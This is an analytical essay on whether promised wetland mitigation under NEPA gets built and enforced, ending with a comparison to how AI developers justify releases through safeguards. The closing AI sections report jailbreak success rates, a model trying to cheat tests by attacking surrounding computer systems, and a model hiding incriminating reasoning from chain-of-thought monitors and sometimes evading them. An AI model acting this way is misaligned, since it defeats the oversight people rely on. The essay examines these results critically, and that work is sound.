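The 2005 figures show that 24 percent of permit holders reported, but evidence from California doesn't support concluding that the other 76 percent did nothing. Permit holders there met conditions requiring mitigation monitoring only about 53 percent of the time, yet they scored about 85 percent for carrying out the work on site. Sponsors are evidently much better at doing the work than at reporting it. The agency may also have received some reports that were never filed.

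A missing report should still lower confidence somewhat, and how much depends on the local habit of reporting. Suppose that 80 of every 100 sponsors build their marsh and half of those send a report, while sponsors who build nothing send none. Then 60 files have no report, and 40 of the 60 belong to sponsors who did the work. A reviewer who finds an empty file should drop from 80 percent confidence to about 67. If nine in ten of the builders report, only 28 files are empty, and just eight of them belong to sponsors who built. Now the empty file means that the marsh probably isn't there. (The numbers are invented, although California's 53 percent makes the first case plausible.)

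So a file with no reports in St. Paul today is a much stronger warning sign than it was in 2005. When a district collects reports from everybody, each missing one is more informative, so the district has reason to chase them even if nobody has time to read every page.

Counting files that contain monitoring records can also overstate how much supervision took place. GAO found that some monitoring reports were only a few pages long and gave little information about the site. In one case, the operator of a sand and gravel mine told the Corps in March 2000 that work had begun and that restoration could not start until digging ended, and the file contained nothing after that. In another, an inspector visited a shop development in December 2000 and found the building almost finished and the wetland work still under way. The inspector recommended another visit, but the file contained no evidence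 of one.

Certificates from the sponsor are also weak evidence that mitigation was carried out. According to the 2007 California review, local agencies certified their own compliance and Caltrans made very few inspections, usually looking at one set of plans per agency per year.

Anyone challenging or reviewing a finding should therefore describe a gap in the file accurately. The file can show that the Corps has no record of the county building the marsh, but showing that the county did not build it takes a photograph, a survey or a visit. The missing record still matters, because an agency without records cannot show that its finding turned out to be right, and the sponsor is in breach if its permit required the reports.

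### What goes with follow-through

None of these studies was designed to test what makes sponsors keep their promises, for example by comparing similar projects that differed in one respect. The patterns they report are still suggestive, and the most detailed are the California scores by type of condition.

| Type of condition | Average compliance score (%) |
|---|---|
| Pay a third party, such as a mitigation bank | 99.3 |
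| Carry out the work on the site | 84.8 |
| Provide the required acreage | 81.5 |
| Protect the site | 81.3 |
| Meet success and performance standards | 76.4 |
| Maintain the site | 76.0 |
| Monitor and submit reports | 59.5 |

Compliance is highest for a single early act, such as paying a mitigation bank, and lower for duties that continue after the sponsor has what it wanted, such as years of weeding. The 99.3 percent figure shows that permit holders paid, but not that the bank's wetland works. The last row is uncertain because the researchers could not assess the monitoring conditions for more than half the permits.

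Reviews have also found gaps in funding for mitigation. FHWA and Caltrans found that state highway projects had no separate fund for environmental commitments after construction ended, so long-term measures risked losing their budget at that point. Twenty years later, some files in the 2026 wetland review listed a sum for financial guarantees without giving a reason for the amount, and others described the long-term care a site would need but not who would pay for it.

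Sponsors also seem to respond when the agency still controls something they need. Omaha's inspectors mainly visit banks and in-lieu-fee sites when the operator asks for more credits to sell, which is when the operator has the most reason to fix a problem. A county whose road is already open no longer needs anything comparable from the agency. This may partly explain why banks had much better records than permit holders in 2005, although banks are also specialists that deal with the Corps repeatedly.

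Clear wording probably helps too. The researchers found some California conditions too vague to assess and thought that clearer ones would improve compliance. In several of the 2005 files, the permit omitted crucial details of the mitigation, and district staff told the auditors that they could not enforce what the permit did not specify.

In California, compliance did not differ significantly between regions and did not improve over the period. The researchers had hoped to tell the water board where to concentrate its checks, but they found the problems too widespread to recommend a narrow focus.

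Whether a built wetland works depends mostly on its water and location. The National Research Council advised sponsors to prefer restoring former wetlands to creating new ones, to avoid over-engineered structures, and to choose sites by considering the whole river basin. It warned that nobody could yet restore fens and bogs effectively. A promise to replace one therefore deserves no credit in a finding of no significant impact, however carefully the permit binds the sponsor.

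### What a reviewer can assume about the bypass

The agency can use these audits as a starting point for the county's marsh and adjust for local facts. The county belongs to the group with the weaker record because it would build the marsh itself and maintain it with its own staff. In California, a little over a quarter of files fell short on acreage, which is consistent with the national range of 70 to 76 percent. At 76 percent, even marshes that replaced all the lost storage would fail the earlier residual-effect test across a set of similar roads.

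The evidence on wetland quality includes no figure for flood storage. It does suggest that an agency should distrust a forecast based on plant cover or on area alone, because neither is a good indicator of how well the wetland works. The forecast deserves more confidence if the farmland is a drained marsh that the county can restore by blocking the ditches than if the county has to dig a basin in dry ground.

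The agency can improve on these general figures by searching its own files for replacement marshes it approved in the same valley ten or more years ago, and sending someone to inspect them. The Council on Environmental Quality similarly advised agencies in 2011 to consider past mitigation failures so that they would not carry unsupported assumptions into new assessments. Five marshes would be a small sample, but an engineer could survey them in a week, and the results would be more relevant to the county's promise than a national average from 2001. If the agency cannot find the files, it should disclose that in the assessment too.

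## What can be done when mitigation is missing or fails

Suppose a county promised to build fifteen acres of marsh as mitigation for a bypass. Because of that promise, the Army Corps of Engineers made a finding of no significant impact and let the county skip a full environmental impact statement. Two years after the bypass opened, the marsh site is still a bean field, and the houses downstream now flood most springs. The finding has turned out to be wrong, but that does not by itself give anyone the power to make the county build the marsh. That power has to come from the permit, another law or an agreement, and some of it may have expired before anyone checked the site.

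### What the agency and other regulators can do

If the permit requires the marsh, the county is in breach and the Corps can act without relying on NEPA. It can order the county to comply, suspend or revoke the permit, or seek penalties. Revoking a permit does little once the road is open, so a penalty or a repair agreement with dates is more realistic. In 2011 the Council on Environmental Quality advised agencies to use their permit powers this way. It also advised any agency that unexpectedly lost the money for its own mitigation not to proceed until it had found the money or assessed the effects of going without the mitigation. That advice helps only if the shortage appears before construction.

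If the promise appears only in the environmental assessment, the Corps has almost nothing to enforce. It can write to the county and consider the failure when the county next applies for a permit. CEQ wanted later reviews to start from actual conditions, which here means fifteen fewer acres of marsh in the valley than the old assessment predicted.

The state water agency that certified the fill may have attached its own conditions, which it can enforce against the county even if the Corps does nothing. The families should ask for both agencies' documents, because each agency may assume that the other is monitoring the field.

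An agency may also decline to act, as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did in the dispute behind the Sixth Circuit's *City of Blue Ash v. McLucas* (1979). Blue Ash, Ohio, opposed a 4,000-foot runway at a Cincinnati-owned airport within Blue Ash's limits. It later accepted a 3,500-foot version that would deter jets, and Cincinnati agreed to ban jets except in emergencies. The FAA, which was considering a grant for the work, recorded the agreement in its impact statement. Once the runway was finished, the regional airport authority had the FAA publish a notice that closed the airport only to jets that failed a noise standard. Blue Ash asked the FAA to restore the full ban. The FAA replied that it would not change the notice unless the airport's owner or operator asked, which left the decision with the bodies that had broken the promise.

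That case involved one airport in the 1970s, and the FAA was refusing to correct a notice, not refusing to impose a fine. It doesn't show how often agencies refuse, but the Corps might give the families the same reason if the marsh were never made a condition of the permit.

### Getting a new analysis while federal action remains

The families could instead ask for a supplement, a new round of NEPA analysis that accounts for what has changed. In *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), the Supreme Court held that an agency must take a hard look at significant new information after its first review, but only while some major federal action remains. The dam in that case was unfinished.

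The limit was decisive in the Supreme Court's *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), a separate dispute from the Utah oil and gas survey. After the Bureau of Land Management approved a plan for public land in Utah, off-road driving there increased. The Alliance argued that the Bureau had to examine this increase as new information. The justices disagreed, reasoning that the federal action was the approval of the plan, which was complete on the day the Bureau approved it.

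Legal Planet's *The problem of stale NEPA reviews* (2013) described the ruling as a significant cut to the duty to supplement (its author disclosed a very small role on the Alliance's side). While the case was pending, Yost and Widman had urged the opposite result because many federal actions are ongoing and conditions can change while an agency carries out a plan. Their argument lost, though it fits land management well, since the Bureau went on managing the land every day.

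Under the ruling, the time for a supplement on the bypass may run out very early. The Corps's action was issuing a permit, which it did before the first truck arrived. A judge could decide that the federal action had ended even though the county still had a year of building ahead. The families would have a better case if the Corps were building the road itself, as it was the dam in *Marsh*, or if the county still needed a federal decision, such as a permit extension or a grant for a second phase. If they hear that the county has asked for either, they should write to the agency before it decides.

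CEQ took a similar view in 2011. When some commenters feared that failed mitigation would force agencies to restart their reviews, CEQ answered that its guidance required no restart and only suggested that agencies consider a supplement if federal action remained. CEQ has since rescinded its NEPA rules, including the supplementation requirement that the justices relied on in *Marsh*, so a challenger now has to argue from the statute, the case law and the agency's own procedures.

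### After the project is finished

The First Circuit's *Ogunquit Village Corporation v. Davis* (1977) is the hardest case for neighbours. The federal Soil Conservation Service agreed to rebuild a white sand dune, more than a mile long, that was blowing away in the seaside village of Ogunquit, Maine. It built the first fifth with sand dredged from the estuary. When that ran short, it bought coarse yellow sand and gravel from inland and began dumping it on the beach in December 1974, finishing in about a month. The villagers protested in January, too late to stop what many of them saw as an "ugly yellow bunker".

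The trial judge found the impact statement plainly defective because it never described the fill. He also found that the villagers had sued over the sand as soon as could reasonably be expected, but they won no remedy. The appeals judges said they were "deeply troubled" by the idea that completing a project puts a violation beyond remedy, and they noted that a court can order a landowner to pull down a building that proves to be a nuisance. The Service had also spent $443,015 of an authorised $804,000, so money for substantial repairs had been available.

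The judges considered ordering only an updated study of possible repairs, though the village had not asked for one. They decided against it because they could not find a rule that would help Ogunquit without inviting suits over minor lapses in many finished projects. They left the problem to Congress but suggested one exception, for an agency that set out to evade NEPA. If the county simply ran out of money, the families downstream of the bypass would find it hard to prove that the Corps had intended to evade the law.

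Neighbours of a subway project in Massachusetts fared better because the digging was still under way. *Enforcing the "Commitments" made in Impact Statements*, a 1980 commentary in the Environmental Law Reporter, describes how the builders in *Red Line Alert v. Adams* used explosives after the impact statement had ruled them out. The judge put the burden on the builders to show that they were following the project's general description, but he withheld an order so that the agency could show that the effects of the blasting were within those predicted.

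A court order for a supplemental environmental review would still not require anyone to build the marsh. The Corps could study the flooding, publish an accurate account of it and leave the bean field as it is. The order is most useful before the road is finished, when a judge can also halt construction and the county has a reason to negotiate.

### Whether a neighbour can enforce the promise itself

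Blue Ash asked the Sixth Circuit to hold the FAA to the jet ban recorded in the impact statement, rather than to order a new study. The court refused because the FAA had described an agreement between other parties and had not agreed to enforce it. The judges thought the logical step was for Blue Ash to sue Cincinnati and the airport authority, and a state court was already hearing such a case.

In *Noe v. Metropolitan Atlanta Rapid Transit Authority* (1981), a woman who lived and ran a bookshop beside a subway construction site sued for an injunction and damages because the noise exceeded the level forecast in the impact statement. The Fifth Circuit held that NEPA gives private citizens no right to sue when a project's effects exceed those forecast. It noted that the Senate's version of the law had recognised each person's right to a healthful environment, but House and Senate negotiators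 removed that provision. The court treated her complaint as a nuisance claim, which belonged under state law.

Today a neighbour would normally sue the federal agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, which avoids the question of whether NEPA itself creates a right to sue. But the 2004 Utah case narrowed that route as well. A judge can compel an agency to take only a specific action that the law requires. The Bureau's plan had said that one area "will be monitored and closed if warranted", and the Supreme Court held that such statements were not enforceable without a clear sign that the Bureau meant to bind itself. A court can still order a planned action that the law already requires, and it can set aside an action that contradicts the plan.

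Neighbours did better in the Ninth Circuit's *Tyler v. Cisneros* (1998), which, unlike the other cases, involved a mitigated finding. The federal housing department, HUD, was helping to pay for low-income housing in San Francisco's Mission District, beside homes eligible for the National Register of Historic Places. To protect those homes, HUD and the city signed an agreement with state and federal preservation bodies that gave the public a procedure for objecting to the designs. HUD and the city both then made findings of no significant impact that depended on the agreement. Homeowners objected to the plans, the city approved them anyway, and the homeowners sued.

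The trial judge threw the case out because HUD had already released the money. The appeals court reversed, finding that HUD still had some authority because the agreement required any signatory that thought its terms could not be met to ask for consultation. As a condition of its funding, the city had accepted federal responsibility for the review and the jurisdiction of the federal courts. The judges also relied on a CEQ regulation under which mitigation that an agency had committed to "shall be implemented".

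The victory was narrow because the judges wrote that the homeowners could at most make HUD consult, and the trial court still had to decide whether they could enforce an agreement they had not signed. The case returned to the same court in 2000 as *Tyler v. Cuomo*, which anyone citing the first ruling should also read. The regulation is no longer in force, so a new claimant would have to rely more on the agreement. The first ruling still helps neighbours because the judges did not accept that every duty ended when the money was released.

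These cases differ mostly over who made the promise and where they put it. The table applies them to the missing marsh.

| Where the promise appears | What the Corps can do | What the families can try |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the assessment | Ask the county to comply, and supplement the analysis if federal action remains | A suit for a supplement, or a nuisance claim under state law |
| In a county resolution that the assessment repeats | The same | A state suit against the county, as in *Blue Ash* |
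| In an agreement that the Corps signed, with a role for the public | Carry out its own duties under the agreement | A federal suit limited to the agreement's terms, as in *Tyler* |
| In the permit | Order compliance, suspend the permit or seek penalties | Pressing the Corps, and in some cases suing the permit holder |

The last row describes the best position for the families, but they would still depend on the Corps. Many environmental laws let citizens sue a permit holder directly. The Clean Water Act's citizen-suit provision lists permits for discharging pollutants but not permits for filling wetlands, and at least one federal appeals court has refused to let citizens use it to enforce a wetland permit's conditions. The families' lawyer would need to check the rule in their circuit before relying on such a suit. A condition in the state's certification may give them another route.

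### How long neighbours have to sue

The default deadline for challenging a federal agency's decision is six years. In December 2025 the House passed a bill, the SPEED Act, that would cut it to 150 days for NEPA cases. Senators put the same limit in the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, the permitting bill that Congress sent to the President in December 2026. As introduced, the bill would also send NEPA cases straight to the appeals courts and limit who can sue and what a judge can order, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Negotiators Reach Agreement on Permitting Reform Text* (2026). Lawyers should check each point against the final text, and a cautious challenger should assume a 150-day deadline until they have.

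The argument for a short time limit on lawsuits is that they delay projects even though agencies usually win. The Western Journal's *Green New Deal Lovers Beware* (2026), a partisan news report, cites a Breakthrough Institute review of appeals court decisions from 2013 to 2022, which found that NEPA suits delayed energy projects by 3.9 years on average and that agencies won 71 percent of the cases. The Congressional Progressive Caucus called a limit of 150 days "unreasonably short".

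A 150-day deadline may be long enough for ordinary findings, since a challenger can read the assessment on the day the agency publishes it. It works badly for mitigated findings because nobody can see a broken promise that early. Suppose the road takes two years to build after the Corps signs the permit, and the marsh has to pass its storage test in the third year after planting. The families would learn of a failure about five years after the permit. They would have roughly a year left to sue under the six-year rule, but they would have missed the 150-day deadline by more than four years.

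The longer deadline helped less than it seems, because a judge reviews a finding on what the agency knew when it signed, and a marsh that fails later does not prove that the forecast was unreasonable. A suit over the Corps's later refusal to supplement or enforce might have its own deadline, and courts will probably have to settle how a 150-day limit applies to it. Meanwhile the families should photograph the field every few months and ask the Corps in writing to act, since a dated refusal is much easier to challenge than silence. Delay can lose them the case even within the deadline. Ogunquit's villagers lost the right to complain about the new dune's shape because they had had some of the documents describing it for more than three years.

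### Whether enforcement belongs in the permitting laws

Judges who turned neighbours away had reasons beyond NEPA's wording. Congress wrote the Clean Water Act and similar laws to control harm, and provided inspectors and penalties to enforce them, while NEPA only requires agencies to study harm before they act. Enforcing every sentence in a NEPA document would make judges the managers of thousands of projects, and could also make the documents worse. The Fifth Circuit expected agencies to "hedge" their forecasts if they faced damages for inaccurate ones, and in the Utah case the justices predicted "much vaguer plans".

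*Enforcing the "Commitments" made in Impact Statements* argues that agencies have no outside reason to follow their impact statements if they can ignore them once construction is under way. The commentary proposes that judges step in when an agency departs from its statement without good reason, or has a good reason but fails to give prompt notice, study the change and invite comments. The change would have to be environmentally significant, and the plaintiffs would have to show that they could not have sued earlier. Courts would usually require a supplement to the statement, even for a finished project, and would order repairs only if the agency's refusal to make them was arbitrary. *EIS Supplements for Improperly Completed Projects*, a Michigan Law Review note, also argues for supplements after completion.

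That answer is stronger for a mitigated finding than for the cases that produced the rule. Ogunquit, Blue Ash, the Atlanta bookseller and the Utah land plan all had a full impact statement. The families by the bypass never got one, because the promised marsh took its place. If the marsh doesn't exist, they can ask for the missing study as a procedure NEPA requires, without asking a judge to choose the outcome.

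The concern that enforcement would lead agencies to write vaguer commitments is also weaker here. The Bureau could write a vaguer land plan with little consequence, but an agency that writes vague mitigation into a mitigated finding may lose the finding in court, as the Corps did in the Louisiana subdivision case. The Fifth Circuit was worried about forecasts, which can be wrong despite everyone's best efforts, whereas the county controls whether it digs a marsh.

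The permitting laws are still the better tool wherever they cover the harm, because a Corps order, unlike a supplement, can get fifteen acres dug. But a wetland permit is unlikely to cover a promise to keep heavy trucks off the road at night, and the office that would enforce the marsh condition also signed the finding and may not want to reopen it. In those cases a late study is a modest remedy, but the families would at least learn how much flooding or noise to expect. Congress seems to be moving away from that remedy. *Senate Permitting Bill Would Reshape Environmental Permitting And Reviews* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the bill as introduced would define NEPA expressly as procedural and informational and confine it to actions under substantial federal control. That would make it harder to argue that any federal action remains once the county has its permit.

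## How AI developers rely on safeguards to claim low added risk

AI developers make a claim much like the county's. A company trains a model that could help somebody make a weapon or break into a computer network, adds measures called safeguards to prevent that, and releases the model because it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering what users ask for, restricting access and monitoring use. The case for release depends on the safeguards continuing to work once the public has the model, just as the finding for the bypass depends on the new marsh storing water.

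The examples here come mainly from two American companies, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Each has published a frontier safety framework, a policy on dangerous AI abilities and the safeguards they call for. The framework sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which the company has promised stronger safeguards. With each major model, both companies also publish a system card, a long report on how they tested the model.

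### From the first test to the release

The developer first measures what the model can do without safeguards and compares that with a threshold. It then applies safeguards, estimates the remaining risk, subtracts the risk that other models already pose, and releases the model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 illustrates these steps. The two are the same model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. In one test, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, planned a defence for rice against an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the three teams without a specialist in the subject did better than all three teams with one. The teams had 16 hours to produce plans that graders estimated would have taken 40 to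 95 working days without AI. Six teams are too few to prove much, but Anthropic considered this its strongest single sign of the ability that matters for new biological weapons.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known type of weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-class experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new one. Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 and judged that it fell short of CB-2, though the company called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than before.

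A lot depends on how the company words the threshold. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, had already objected to a change in the definition of CB-2, which once covered any model that would significantly help threat actors generally. The new definition requires a model to replace an expert, which is harder than helping one, so fewer models reach the threshold. In June Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which sounds much like the older definition. The classification mattered less than it might have, because Anthropic added new filters for advanced biology anyway.

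OpenAI also chooses its own thresholds of harm. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, uses a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. NEPA leaves "significant" vague, but it doesn't let the county define the term.

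Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, programs that detect requests on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. When one triggers in Anthropic's ordinary app, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic also planned a programme to give vetted users Fable 5's full biological abilities for approved work.

For the remaining risk, OpenAI writes a report listing the ways harm could happen, the safeguard against each, how well it works, and how much risk is left. A committee of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. According to its governance framework, the company also documents the foreseeable conditions under which its justification may no longer hold. A finding of no significant impact would be better if it included a similar list of conditions. For the bypass, the first would be that the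 marsh stores less than 16 acre-feet.

The last calculation before release is marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds given the other models and tools already available.

### What subtraction does to the figure

In the invented marsh example, 100 units of harm were cut by 90 percent. If safeguards did the same for an AI model, the residual risk would be 10 units. If attackers could do 8 of those 10 units of harm with a rival's model anyway, the marginal risk would be 2. The developer could fairly describe the same release as having a risk of 100, 10 or 2.

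Both reductions rest on estimates. If the safeguards prevent only 80 percent of the harm, the marginal risk is 12 units, six times the forecast. If half the attackers expected to switch to the rival's model would have given up instead, the marginal risk is 6 units. Readers who see only the final figure can easily miss an error in either estimate.

Subtracting the risk that would exist anyway is a reasonable way to judge whether a release makes the world more dangerous. Under NEPA, agencies similarly compare a project with doing nothing. A county isn't to blame for floods that would have happened without its road, and stopping a model from repeating the instructions for a known poison protects few people if a library already has them.

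Calculating added risk by subtraction works badly when several developers do it at once. If two companies each offer a model that permits the same 10 units of harm, each can truthfully report that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, yet withdrawing both would remove all 10. Subtraction also assumes that one model can substitute for another. Somebody looking for a recipe needs only one source, so a second adds little. But a gang attacking computer networks can run two models at once, and a faster or cheaper one lets it reach more victims. This kind of harm accumulates, as flooding does when successive roads each fill in part of a marsh.

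The baseline can also rise with each release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July, compares the new model with Fable 5, which came out about six weeks earlier. This is sensible because Fable 5 had already been fully assessed, but if each of ten releases adds 2 units of risk to the one before, the total rises by 20 and none of the ten comparisons shows it. OpenAI avoids this problem in its biological threshold by comparing a model's help with the tools available in 2021, a baseline that stays the same as new models come out.

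### What the companies claimed

OpenAI's clearest claims concern GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, that the model had reached the company's highest cybersecurity threshold, called Critical. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model two days later with a summary of its safety results, *Safety overview* (2026).

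| Document and risk | Wording | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, known chemical and biological weapons | "low but still not negligible" | Low absolute risk, with safeguards |
| Same card, new weapons | "low, but higher than for any previous model" | Low absolute risk, but rising |
| Same card, a state obtaining the unprotected abilities | Anthropic does not judge it higher than for "other models currently generally available" | Low marginal risk |
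| Same card, breaking the cyber safeguards | "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" | Adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic, Opus 5 | "not more capable overall" than Fable 5 | Little added to Anthropic's own baseline |
| OpenAI, *Path to Astra* | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release" | Adequate safeguards |
| OpenAI, *Safety overview* | "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol" | Better than the previous model, with no level of risk |

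None of these is a claim of negligible risk, and Anthropic expressly rejects that word for known weapons. Its claims are the closest to a mitigated finding because they give a level for the remaining risk, but no number supports that level. On 25 June Anthropic corrected its description of the risk from the model's own misbehaviour in the summary of the Fable 5 card, changing "low" to "very low" to match the main text. A reader could not have told from the evidence which word was right.

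OpenAI's main claim is about the safeguards, and it does not state how much risk they leave. Its older policy was closer to an absolute limit. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model with more than a "medium risk". OpenAI said it removed the low and medium levels from the 2025 framework because they had played no practical part in its work. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. Outside experts disagreed about the change. The online post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the standard for High capability, the level below Critical, "super vague" and said nobody could tell how much assurance would be enough.

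The evidence for Astra is more specific than the claim. OpenAI tested Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on its own set of jailbreaks, which try to trick a model into giving cyber help despite its safeguards. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding computer systems. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did.

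One result in the OpenAI overview, however, weakens the case for releasing Astra, because monitoring is one of the safeguards on which the release depends. Astra has more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this result, but an estimate of how much protection had been lost would have helped more.

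### When a competitor releases without safeguards

A section on marginal risk in OpenAI's framework would let the company loosen its safeguard requirements in an area where another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release could raise the risk to the whole world and limit how much its own safeguards can reduce it. Before adjusting its requirements, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and assess that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, sharing information to support that claim.

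The argument for the clause is that safeguards slow down or block legitimate work, including work by people defending computer networks, and that this achieves nothing if an attacker can get the same help from a rival without safeguards. The public acknowledgement also constrains the company, because quietly weakening its filters would break its own policy.

The condition about staying ahead of the other developer sets a low standard. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 percent of dangerous requests and a careless rival's stop 40 percent, OpenAI could meet that condition by stopping 45 percent. A third company with the same rule could do the same, and the least careful developer would set the standard for everyone. The condition about overall risk should prevent most of this, but OpenAI makes that assessment itself. It is as if the county offered a smaller marsh because a neighbouring county had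 drained its own wetlands and the houses would flood anyway. The families would want someone other than the county to check that argument.

The clause may be hard for OpenAI to use because it requires knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, the company complained of making important safety decisions without this knowledge. It did not invoke the clause in either of its September documents on Astra, where it argued that it had strengthened its safeguards.

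Under the framework, a rival's release can also affect the decision by an easier route. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. OpenAI attaches none of the three conditions to that judgement. It promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, so a reviewer can check there for any argument that relies on rivals.

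Other developers have had similar provisions. Under a footnote in the 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones, since the risk Anthropic added would then be small. The company would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework had a broader provision, under which the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework made added risk part of the threshold itself, reserving its highest level of risk for a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe. Companies revise these policies often (Anthropic's had reached version 3.3 by June 2026), so a reviewer needs the text in force on the release date.

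### The comparison with a mitigated finding

The comparison between AI assessment and NEPA predates these documents. Andrew Selbst, a law professor, examined it in a 2021 article, *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*. Under the proposals he discussed, developers would study and report a system's social effects, such as discrimination in hiring, before putting it to use. Selbst hoped this would make companies think about harm early and leave records that regulators and the public could learn from. He expected companies' interest in profit and in avoiding lawsuits to weaken the early thinking, but thought the records could still be worth having. The AI Now Institute, a research group, had also drawn on environmental practice in 2018 when it proposed that public agencies assess the automated systems they use.

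Selbst's hope for the records fits system cards fairly well, since outsiders can learn a lot from the cards about how a company reasons. The table below draws a step-by-step parallel with a mitigated finding. Neither that parallel nor the differences that follow it come from Selbst or AI Now, and no regulator or court has adopted the analogy as a standard for AI.

| Step | The county's bypass | An AI model |
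|---|---|---|
| Measure the harm without mitigation | Flooding after the loss of ten acres | What the model can do without refusals and filters |
| Compare it with a threshold | "Significant", a word in the statute | A capability threshold in the developer's own policy |
| Apply mitigation | Fifteen acres of new marsh | Refusals, filters, restricted access, monitoring |
| Estimate what remains | Flood storage still missing | Residual risk |
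| Compare with the world as it would be | The valley without a bypass | Other models and tools, sometimes the developer's own |
| Decide | The Corps signs the finding and issues the permit | Company leaders approve the release |
| Record the promise | Permit conditions | System card and internal reports |
| If the case fails | Write a full impact statement | Add safeguards, restrict access, delay or stop |

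The last row affects all the others. An agency can still approve a harmful project after a full impact statement, but OpenAI's governance framework rules out deploying a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards reduce it. This rule is stricter than NEPA's, so it gives the company a stronger reason to build safeguards, much as Karkkainen argued that the threat of a full statement makes sponsors reduce harm. It also gives the company a stronger reason to conclude that the safeguards are sufficient.

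On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It had paused some training for two weeks that summer and delayed its largest planned run for longer. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement, which is far less time than most environmental assessments take. OpenAI had been building cyber safeguards for earlier models since February, so the work took longer than 27 days, but outsiders had little time to examine the case before the release.

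### Where the comparison breaks down

No agency has the Corps's role of independent reviewer for an AI model. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership approves or rejects it, and a board committee provides oversight. Anthropic had outside bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the research group METR test its model, but used their results to inform its own decision. The difference is partly one of degree, because some agencies review their own projects, as the Forest Service did with its logging road in Vermont.

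Governments can still intervene. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page for the system card, reports that access to both models was suspended on 12 June 2026, following a US government export-control directive. That was three days after the date on the card. If the page is right, the order came after Anthropic had decided the risk was acceptable, so it did not replace an agency's review. By late July Anthropic was again describing Fable 5 as its most capable model for general access.

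A road buries its ten acres once, but the harm from a released model can grow as people get better at using it. OpenAI treats any single test of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because new tools and methods can draw out more abilities later. The 100 units of harm in the earlier example could therefore become 150 with no change to the model, and safeguards that still stopped 90 percent would leave 15 units instead of 10.

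Continued use also lets a company that runs the model on its own computers see how people use it and tighten a filter or close an account, whereas the Corps has little control over the county once the road is open. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes protections at each stage, from isolated computer environments during research to safeguards against misuse after release. Someone has to keep paying for these protections. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring its internal training and testing added roughly 20 percent to the computing used for the monitored work. A company under pressure to save money is tempted to cut spending on safeguards, just as a county council is tempted to cut its budget for clearing culverts.

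Safeguards also face people who are trying to defeat them. The nearest equivalent in the NEPA cases is the mound of earth that the Forest Service hoped would keep riders off the logging road, and those riders only had to find a way around it. If each attempt to trick Astra had the 8.5 percent chance of success found in OpenAI's test, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards, including tighter limits on accounts it considers risky. But an average refusal rate is a poor guide to what a determined attacker can do, and attackers share the methods that work.

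A developer can change a safeguard within days. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 is dated 9 June, and by 11 June the company had changed how one group of safeguards behaved and rewritten the passages that described them. Quick changes are useful when someone finds a hole, but they also mean that the safeguards in force may differ from the ones the company tested. Anthropic said it had favoured broad filters to launch Fable 5 sooner and would make them more precise afterwards, and OpenAI planned to keep adjusting Astra's safeguards to reduce unnecessary interruptions. More precise filters are not necessarily weaker, but somebody has to check whether they are, as with the relaxed standards in the Corps's wetland files.

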